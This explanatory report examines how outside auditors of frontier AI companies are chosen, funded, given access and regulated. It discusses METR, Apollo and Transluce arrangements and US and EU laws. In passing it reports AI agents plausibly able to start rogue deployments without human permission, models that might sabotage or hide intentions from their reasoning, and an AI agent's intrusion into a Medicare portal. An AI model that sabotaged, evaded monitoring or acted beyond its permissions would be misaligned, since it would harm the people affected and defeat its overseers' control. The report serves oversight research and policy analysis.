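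In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the checklist has serious gaps. One checklist question is whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor, so someone who left the developer last week, or who is negotiating for a job there, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman cites an assessment of Anthropic in which the recorded answer was "No" although one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

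AEF-1 also doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, although a competitor may want a harsh result. The main US heart associations count ties to makers of competing products as relevant. They let an expert with such a tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

AEF-1 includes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, and a careful evaluator would probably count a job offer as one. But a checklist is most useful to people who would not have thought of the problem themselves. The Forum could close these gaps with a few more questions, but evaluators would still be under pressure because they want access to the next model, which the company controls.

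### Who should pay

The best experimental evidence on auditors' pay comes from pollution control. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned some industrial plants in Gujarat, India, to a new audit system. Plants had previously chosen and paid their own auditors. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution standard, and the plants reduced their emissions. The reform changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much payment alone matters. A measurement of smoke is also easier to repeat than a judgement about an AI company's safety decisions.

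When the audited company pays, the money is available as soon as it wants an audit, and it may be more willing to cooperate and to act on the report. But this arrangement can also give the company all four powers. A fixed fee and a contract lasting several years would reduce the pressure on the auditor, provided the company couldn't end the contract because of a finding.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund that selects and pays assessors. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they put at roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. Even $10 million would pay for up to ten AAL-2 audits at $1 million each. The fund would also rotate assessors after a set period to keep them from growing too close to one company, although each new team would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. An independent non-profit would run the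 fund, but they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start it. That would give the industry early influence over the fund's rules. As long as contributions are voluntary, companies can also leave if they dislike the results.

Philanthropy lets an evaluator work without fees from the companies it examines. METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses any made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. However, donors can change their minds, and their interests affect which risks get attention. They may also own shares in AI companies, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose this.

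Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk they cover, so Brundage and colleagues consider them natural customers for accurate audits. German business owners set a precedent when they founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion in 1865. It grew into the TÜV inspection companies. But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to pay for. If the law doesn't hold anyone liable for emotional dependence on a chatbot, the insurer has little reason to investigate it. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI harms from their coverage, because one failure could affect many customers at once.

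Governments can fund work that no customer would pay for, and they don't depend on repeat business from AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute has reported annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. But public bodies often can't match industry salaries, and a government may be lenient with a national champion or change its priorities after an election.

Brundage and colleagues recommend no single arrangement because there is so little evidence. The ministry could sensibly include the cost of the audit in the price it negotiates with the developer, then choose and pay the auditor itself. The developer would still provide some of the money but could no longer choose the auditor. The ministry has interests too, since a minister who has already announced the chatbot may not want it to fail. A panel that includes clinicians and patients should therefore choose the auditor.

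### Personal ties and a small profession

Auditors who are financially independent of AI companies can still have personal ties to them. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics also pointed to links with effective altruism, a movement whose donors have funded much of the work on AI safety. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials replied that the field has always been small and that people from AI companies are well suited to the work.

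Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the Forum's twelve members, many of which share funders, former employers or board members. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised organisations employed only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. The field's small size explains these ties, but they can still be harmful.

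Evaluators' shared beliefs probably influence which questions they ask more than how they answer them. People who fear that humanity will lose control of AI might judge a company too harshly, or trust former colleagues who share their fears. They may also spend most of their effort on that risk and never notice that a model gives the wrong drug dose when it answers in Hausa. The letter's signatories include Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, so support for its conditions extends beyond effective altruism. But staffing audits with such a range of people would be much harder than getting them to sign a letter. The profession would need to recruit clinicians, social scientists and academics, and train them to do this work.

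Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving from a company to its auditor or from the auditor to the company. Auditors who hope to join the company have a reason to please it, and those who recently left it may still own its shares. Long waits would exclude many of the few available experts, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit. Lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company, and everyone else involved should disclose any stake they hold. A lead auditor could still sign work that a former employee had directed, so the audit report should list each person's role.

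### Accreditation and an "auditor of auditors"

Accreditation would help buyers recognise competent auditors, especially buyers such as a ministry that can't judge technical skill. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with additional certificates in subjects such as cybersecurity. People without certificates could still do limited tasks. However, an examination can't test whether somebody will resist pressure from a client, and requirements that are expensive to meet may protect established firms from competition. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that one body should provide both accreditation and funding. That could stop auditors depending on the companies they audit, but it would make every evaluator dependent on the same institution.

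Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors, and governments would have final approval of its standards. To limit capture, several governments could appoint board members, and many members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

The oversight body could give a second auditor the same access and have it repeat the work. Without settled standards, a single disagreement wouldn't show which auditor was wrong, but repeated disagreement in the same direction could. Suppose the second auditor repeats ten of a firm's audits and is harsher in nine. If harsher and milder results were equally likely, the chance of getting at least nine harsher results would be 11/1,024, or about 1%, so the body would have good reason to investigate the firm. The drawback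 of repeating audits is that the firm's clients would have to open their records twice.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. This could happen if the standards reward complete paperwork, or if accreditation lets a company claim that it did all anyone could expect.

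### What a published report must state

Readers can allow for an auditor's ties and limits only if they know about them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of information to accompany an audit: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, what safeguards protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

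Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outsiders, dated 2023 to 2025, on a scale of 0 to 2 for each subject. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had examined, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity, which includes how the auditors were chosen and paid. None of the reports stated what would make its results out of date. The researchers also examined 21 laws, standards and company policies, of which only eight called for information about integrity and two about access.

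These scores measure disclosure rather than quality, so a report that admitted and justified having no outside review could receive full marks for review. The sample also predates AEF-1, so current reports may be better. Still, the lowest scores were for the information a reader would need to detect capture.

The ministry's auditors could add two subjects that the audit card does not list separately, redactions and disagreements. Their published summary might contain entries like these:

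| Subject | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Doses and replies to patients in distress, in English and Hausa; no examination of misuse for weapons |
| Access | Twelve weeks with the live system, filter settings and change records; the developer refused access to training data |
| Methods | 3,000 dose questions in each language, a pass mark set before testing, and two clinicians grading each answer |
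| Funding and ties | The ministry chose the auditors and paid a fixed fee; one team member left the developer 14 months ago and graded no answers |
| Redactions | The developer requested four and the auditors accepted three, none of which affects the conclusions |
| Disagreements | The developer disputes two grades; one of the five auditors would have delayed the Hausa service |
| Expiry | The conclusion lapses after 12 months, or earlier if anyone changes the model, instructions, filters or medicines database |

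The entry on methods needs explanation as well as numbers. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, asks evaluators to explain why their measures suit the purpose and how far the results apply elsewhere. Here the auditors would have to say whether their 3,000 questions resemble the ones patients ask.

The developer should see a draft so that it can correct factual errors and identify confidential material. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record the developer's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final audit record with the auditors' replies. If the developer persuades the auditors to change "dangerous" to "imprecise", readers should be able to see both words and the reason for the change.

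## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Evaluators of the leading AI companies mostly have to negotiate their rights with the companies they examine, whereas a ministry that buys a chatbot can make the auditor's rights a condition of the sale. In the autumn of 2025, METR's access at Anthropic consisted largely of confidential documents and written answers to questions. A year later, six METR employees had company laptops and desks in Anthropic's offices.

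### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In the shallowest arrangement, the evaluator checks a company's written safety argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's case that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to commit sabotage, meaning harmful acts they take on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. From 20 August 2025, a small METR team read the unredacted report, a critique by Anthropic's own staff and some of the company's test data. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide dangerous abilities. METR wanted to check the answers with employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published the review on 28 October.

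When METR questioned Anthropic about its report, Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave bad intentions out of that reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication under a confidentiality agreement and made no changes. METR could not directly verify some of the figures it received, and the method would work poorly if a company lied.

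METR published four more reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the following year, and they became more critical. In March 2026, METR (2026) found the evidence in a report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear. In May, METR (2026) concluded that another report did not adequately support its claim about the risk of AI automating research. According to METR, that claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of their colleagues could disagree, at 95% confidence. METR also objected to how Anthropic framed the questions.

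The review published in November shows what evaluators can learn from a private version of a company's report. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close the estimate was to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

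### Four companies and the right to leave silently

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR tested models itself to find out whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

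METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected this limit to weaken within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could use. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. But until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without METR disclosing that it had taken part. The results are therefore hard to generalise from. If a fifth company had joined, received a damaging private report and withdrawn, the public report would still have named only four companies.

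Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admitted that it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. An evaluator should leave out claims it can't defend, but METR also said its need for good relationships with the companies had affected such decisions. It may therefore have applied a stricter test to criticism than to praise. Readers can't check this, but METR's disclosure lets them allow for the possibility.

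### The September pledges

The break-in at Hugging Face increased the pressure to give outside evaluators deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent, and an evaluator can't examine those procedures through an API.

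In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Their role would include checking that the company followed its safety commitments, reporting incidents and examining how it trained models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. These promises went further than the White House agreement to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, which left open how much access the auditors would have.

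### OpenAI's narrower agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with selected tests, transcripts and a handful of models |
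| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

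Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the most detailed terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff who work on site and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

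Transluce will test at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. This restriction could hide the most serious findings. If that model deceived its testers and the released ones did not, the committee would learn of it but the public would not. This is a substantial gap because recent incidents involved unreleased models.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an examination of OpenAI's models during training, testing and internal use. Apollo has stress-tested OpenAI's methods before, so it knows them well but may now be judging work it influenced. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If an engineer mentioned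 that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal. This rule keeps rumours out of the report but gives the company some control over what its employees can reveal.

Goodfire has a different role, which Mowshowitz thinks looks like contract work because its findings are meant chiefly to help OpenAI improve its models. Under the definitions used here, that would make Goodfire a second party. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its autonomy, but it does not make the work an independent audit.

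Critics objected that OpenAI had promised more. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

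OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners and the work they will do, but said the agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge. That seems right, because although a pilot may reasonably start small, "employee-like" already has a fairly plain meaning, and few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues.

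### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the pledge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that the team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

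Anthropic can't veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. A company that redacts too much therefore has to expect the evaluator to complain publicly.

Access is of little use to evaluators who lack the skills to interpret what they find. Irene Solaiman, who led the work on social impacts described earlier and is now policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter, since Anthropic says the two companies are in early discussions about evaluation work.

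Anthropic has also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, but Accenture would struggle to meet that standard. Anthropic has described a partnership in which the two companies formed a joint business group and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude. Accenture therefore profits when businesses adopt Claude. Arthur Andersen had a similar conflict of interest at Enron, where it earned consulting fees from the company it audited. Separate teams and disclosure could reduce the pressure on individual evaluators, but Accenture as a whole would still gain from a favourable report.

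### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research is the most ambitious so far. In September, Anthropic said that AI had not brought a sustained doubling of its pace of development. That claim was too broad to check with a ten-day test of one model. METR instead spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, which amounts to about half a year of one person's work. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

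The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and surveys. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

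That interval covers only some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The benchmark tasks also mostly have clear answers, so Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the finding may not extend to more complex work.

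METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. On that reading, METR's central estimate is compatible with Anthropic's statement in September, because neither implies that AI alone doubled the rate.

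The exact figure matters for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold is met if overall progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. The estimate of 1.9 has too wide a margin to settle whether it has, so readers would want to see the other evidence.

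METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

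The assessment began two months before the October announcement, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. The terms for METR's six embedded staff limit redactions to agreed categories. Those categories include model design, though, so the next report may show whether the new wording makes much difference.

### Access without published evidence

The METR team saw the evidence, but the public has to rely on the team's judgement of it, a difficulty summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). This reliance matters more because the evidence was unclear. METR said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them, so another competent team might have reached a different conclusion.

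Before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued in a personal capacity, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra considers most companies' safety claims too vague to verify, and wants outsiders to produce new evidence about the risks. Publishing it would let companies learn from one another, bring in scientists who don't work for them, and help readers tell good evaluators from lenient ones. Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property will require some redactions.

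Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If faster AI research is the danger, publishing the methods that sped up one company's research could increase it. But this is a stronger reason to redact the methods than to redact every measurement of their effects. Companies could let a second team, which they had not chosen, read the same evidence and publish its own conclusion. The public still could not examine the redacted evidence, but it would no longer depend on one team's interpretation.

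### Whether METR can check Anthropic

In September, before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that such ties would often disqualify a financial auditor. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts tokens, which are worth a great deal. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

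METR is also small, with about 35 employees according to a figure Gyges cites. Placing six people at each of the six companies that signed the White House agreement would take 36 people, about its entire staff.

The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR, unlike bank supervisors, has no legal powers.

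METR's record is evidence against part of this criticism. It found Anthropic's case inadequate in May, and in November it disclosed that the company had removed most of the key evidence. A captured evaluator would have been unlikely to publish either finding. The record doesn't show what METR would do if a finding put all of its access at risk. METR can inform the public about Anthropic, but it has no legal power to make the company change anything.

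### The arrangements against the minimum conditions

None of these arrangements meets all five conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. The table leaves out Accenture, whose other business with Anthropic conflicts with the independence condition, and Goodfire, whose work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers.

| Arrangement | Independence | Different viewpoints | Transparency | Protection from retaliation | Access |
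|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | METR takes no payment | Each review gives METR's view alone | Conclusions public, some evidence withheld | Weak: Anthropic decides whether to share the next report | Mainly documents and written answers |
| *Frontier Risk Report* | No payment; companies could not approve the final text | METR alone | METR noted only the redactions it judged highly relevant | Weak: companies could leave silently | Internal models and selected information |
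| OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff | Several organisations, all chosen by OpenAI | Reports can explain their limits; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | Partial: Transluce can take disputes to a board committee | Selected models, records and staff |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic | No payment, but free tokens | METR alone | Most of the key evidence redacted, and METR could disclose this | Weak: further access depends on Anthropic | Extensive records and about 15 interviews, with limits |
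| METR's six staff at Anthropic | No payment, but social ties | SecureBio also evaluates Anthropic | No veto, narrow redactions and a right to criticise them | Weak: Anthropic can end the access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |

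## Laws that require audits

No US law yet requires developers of frontier AI to let in outside auditors, so METR's staff can stay at Anthropic only as long as the company agrees. Illinois will be the first state to require this, starting in 2028. The table shows the main rules and pledges as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who it covers | What an outsider must examine | What the company publishes | Maximum penalty |
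|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Each year from 2028, whether the developer follows the Act's rules on safety frameworks | A summary and the redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties for large ones | Nothing | A safety framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
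| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Nothing | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model, before release, with two exceptions | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
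| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Each year, whether the service meets its duties under the Act | The audit report and the company's response | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and agencies that use automated hiring tools | Bias by sex, race and ethnicity, within the year before use | A summary of the results | $500, then up to $1,500 per violation |
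| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | Whether internal safety controls work | Nothing specified; reports go to a board committee | None |

### Illinois and its definition of an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the bill.

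The auditor mainly checks whether the company has a safety framework and follows it. The framework must cover subjects such as danger thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, but the company decides what to promise on each. If a company promises to test every model's ability to help with biological weapons before employees use it widely, a single missed test would put it in breach. A company that promises to do so "where appropriate" could skip several tests and still pass.

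The framework also covers only catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. If a chatbot recommended fatal doses to 60 patients in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would fall outside this definition.

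An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". It doesn't need a licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor a fee, but the fee can't depend on the result.

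The Act does not define a financial interest. Shares would surely count, but a consulting contract might not, so it is unclear whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, its business partner. The Act also does not limit how many years one firm can audit the same company, or stop a developer from interviewing several auditors and hiring the most lenient.

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of documents that the company publishes. The company may require auditors to read them on its premises without taking notes. The right to "materials" clearly covers documents, but the Act doesn't mention interviewing staff or testing an unreleased model, so an auditor should settle both in the contract.

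The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. It must also name the staff who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The company must publish the report within 30 days but may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, provided it describes and justifies each redaction as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. Another clause refers to unredacted reports that officials may hold, but the Act does not clearly give them the right to demand one.

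Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The maximum of $1 million for a first violation is about what Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-2 audit to cost, so the fine alone gives a rich company little reason to hire an auditor. Bad publicity may matter more. From January 2027, the Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement. The agency will publish a list of those that have done so, which anyone will be able to compare with the published audits.

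### California, New York and the deadlines for reporting incidents

Mintz's *AI Washington Report August 2026 Edition* (2026) calls California and New York "disclosure-only regimes". Both states require large developers to publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer can therefore comply by stating that no outside evaluators were involved. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

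All three states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, and the EU code of practice has its own deadlines.

| Rule | Deadline for reporting to the authorities |
|---|---|
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | 72 hours |
| Illinois, from 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
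| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

A short reporting deadline achieves little if the law defines incidents narrowly. The state laws would probably not have required OpenAI to report its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal. Under the Illinois definition, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and California's definition is similar. The laws also require companies to notify only state officials, not the organisation that the model broke into.

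*The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that Congress has not passed, would go further than Illinois. It counts loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to a model's weights as critical safety incidents even if no one is hurt, whereas Illinois requires an injury or death in both cases.

### The European Union's two routes

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. By default, these include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet this duty. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to running their own tests.

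The code allows two exceptions. A company needs no outside evaluator for a given risk if it can show that the new model is at least as safe in that respect as a model already assessed. It may also proceed without one if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case it must allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies could use this second exception often, because so few people do this work. A regulator should ask what fee, access and timetable the company offered, since unattractive terms would also leave it without applicants, even if there were no real shortage of evaluators.

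The code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Act's duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. A company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover could be fined up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

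Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires something closer to a conventional audit, an annual examination of whether the company has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The auditor must not have provided other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months and must promise not to provide any in the following 12. No firm may audit the same service for more than ten years in a row, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules would exclude an auditor that also sold consulting to its client, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron, if the consulting concerned the matters under audit, but they still let the company choose and pay its auditor.

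The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the company has a month to explain what it will change, or why it won't follow a recommendation. Illinois requires the auditor to recommend improvements after finding a breach but doesn't require the company to respond.

The first audit of ChatGPT under this law should be due around the end of 2027. ChatGPT was designated because of its search function, so the auditor may have to decide how many ordinary conversations to examine. OpenAI may well argue for a narrow scope, and the Commission may have to settle the question before the audit starts.

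### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports.

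The accord at first had no dates. In December the companies agreed to hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by the same day. Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The auditors could start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check exist. This could help if they get to comment on the standards, but they would later be judging rules they helped to write.

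The agreement has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the accord says its steps may eventually belong in law. For now, a company that missed the December deadline would risk embarrassment and the government's displeasure.

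Companies that signed the accord are still subject to other laws. California forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own frameworks. If a company wrote the accord's audit into its framework and then falsely claimed to have done the audit, the state could seek a penalty. Companies can also face ordinary lawsuits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action that accuses OpenAI of breaking a California computer-access law through the Hugging Face incident.

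The accord as it stands could not replace the Illinois audit. The Illinois General Assembly allows a developer to comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if the federal requirements for audits and incident reports are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress could still override state law altogether, and Duball notes that it has tried before.

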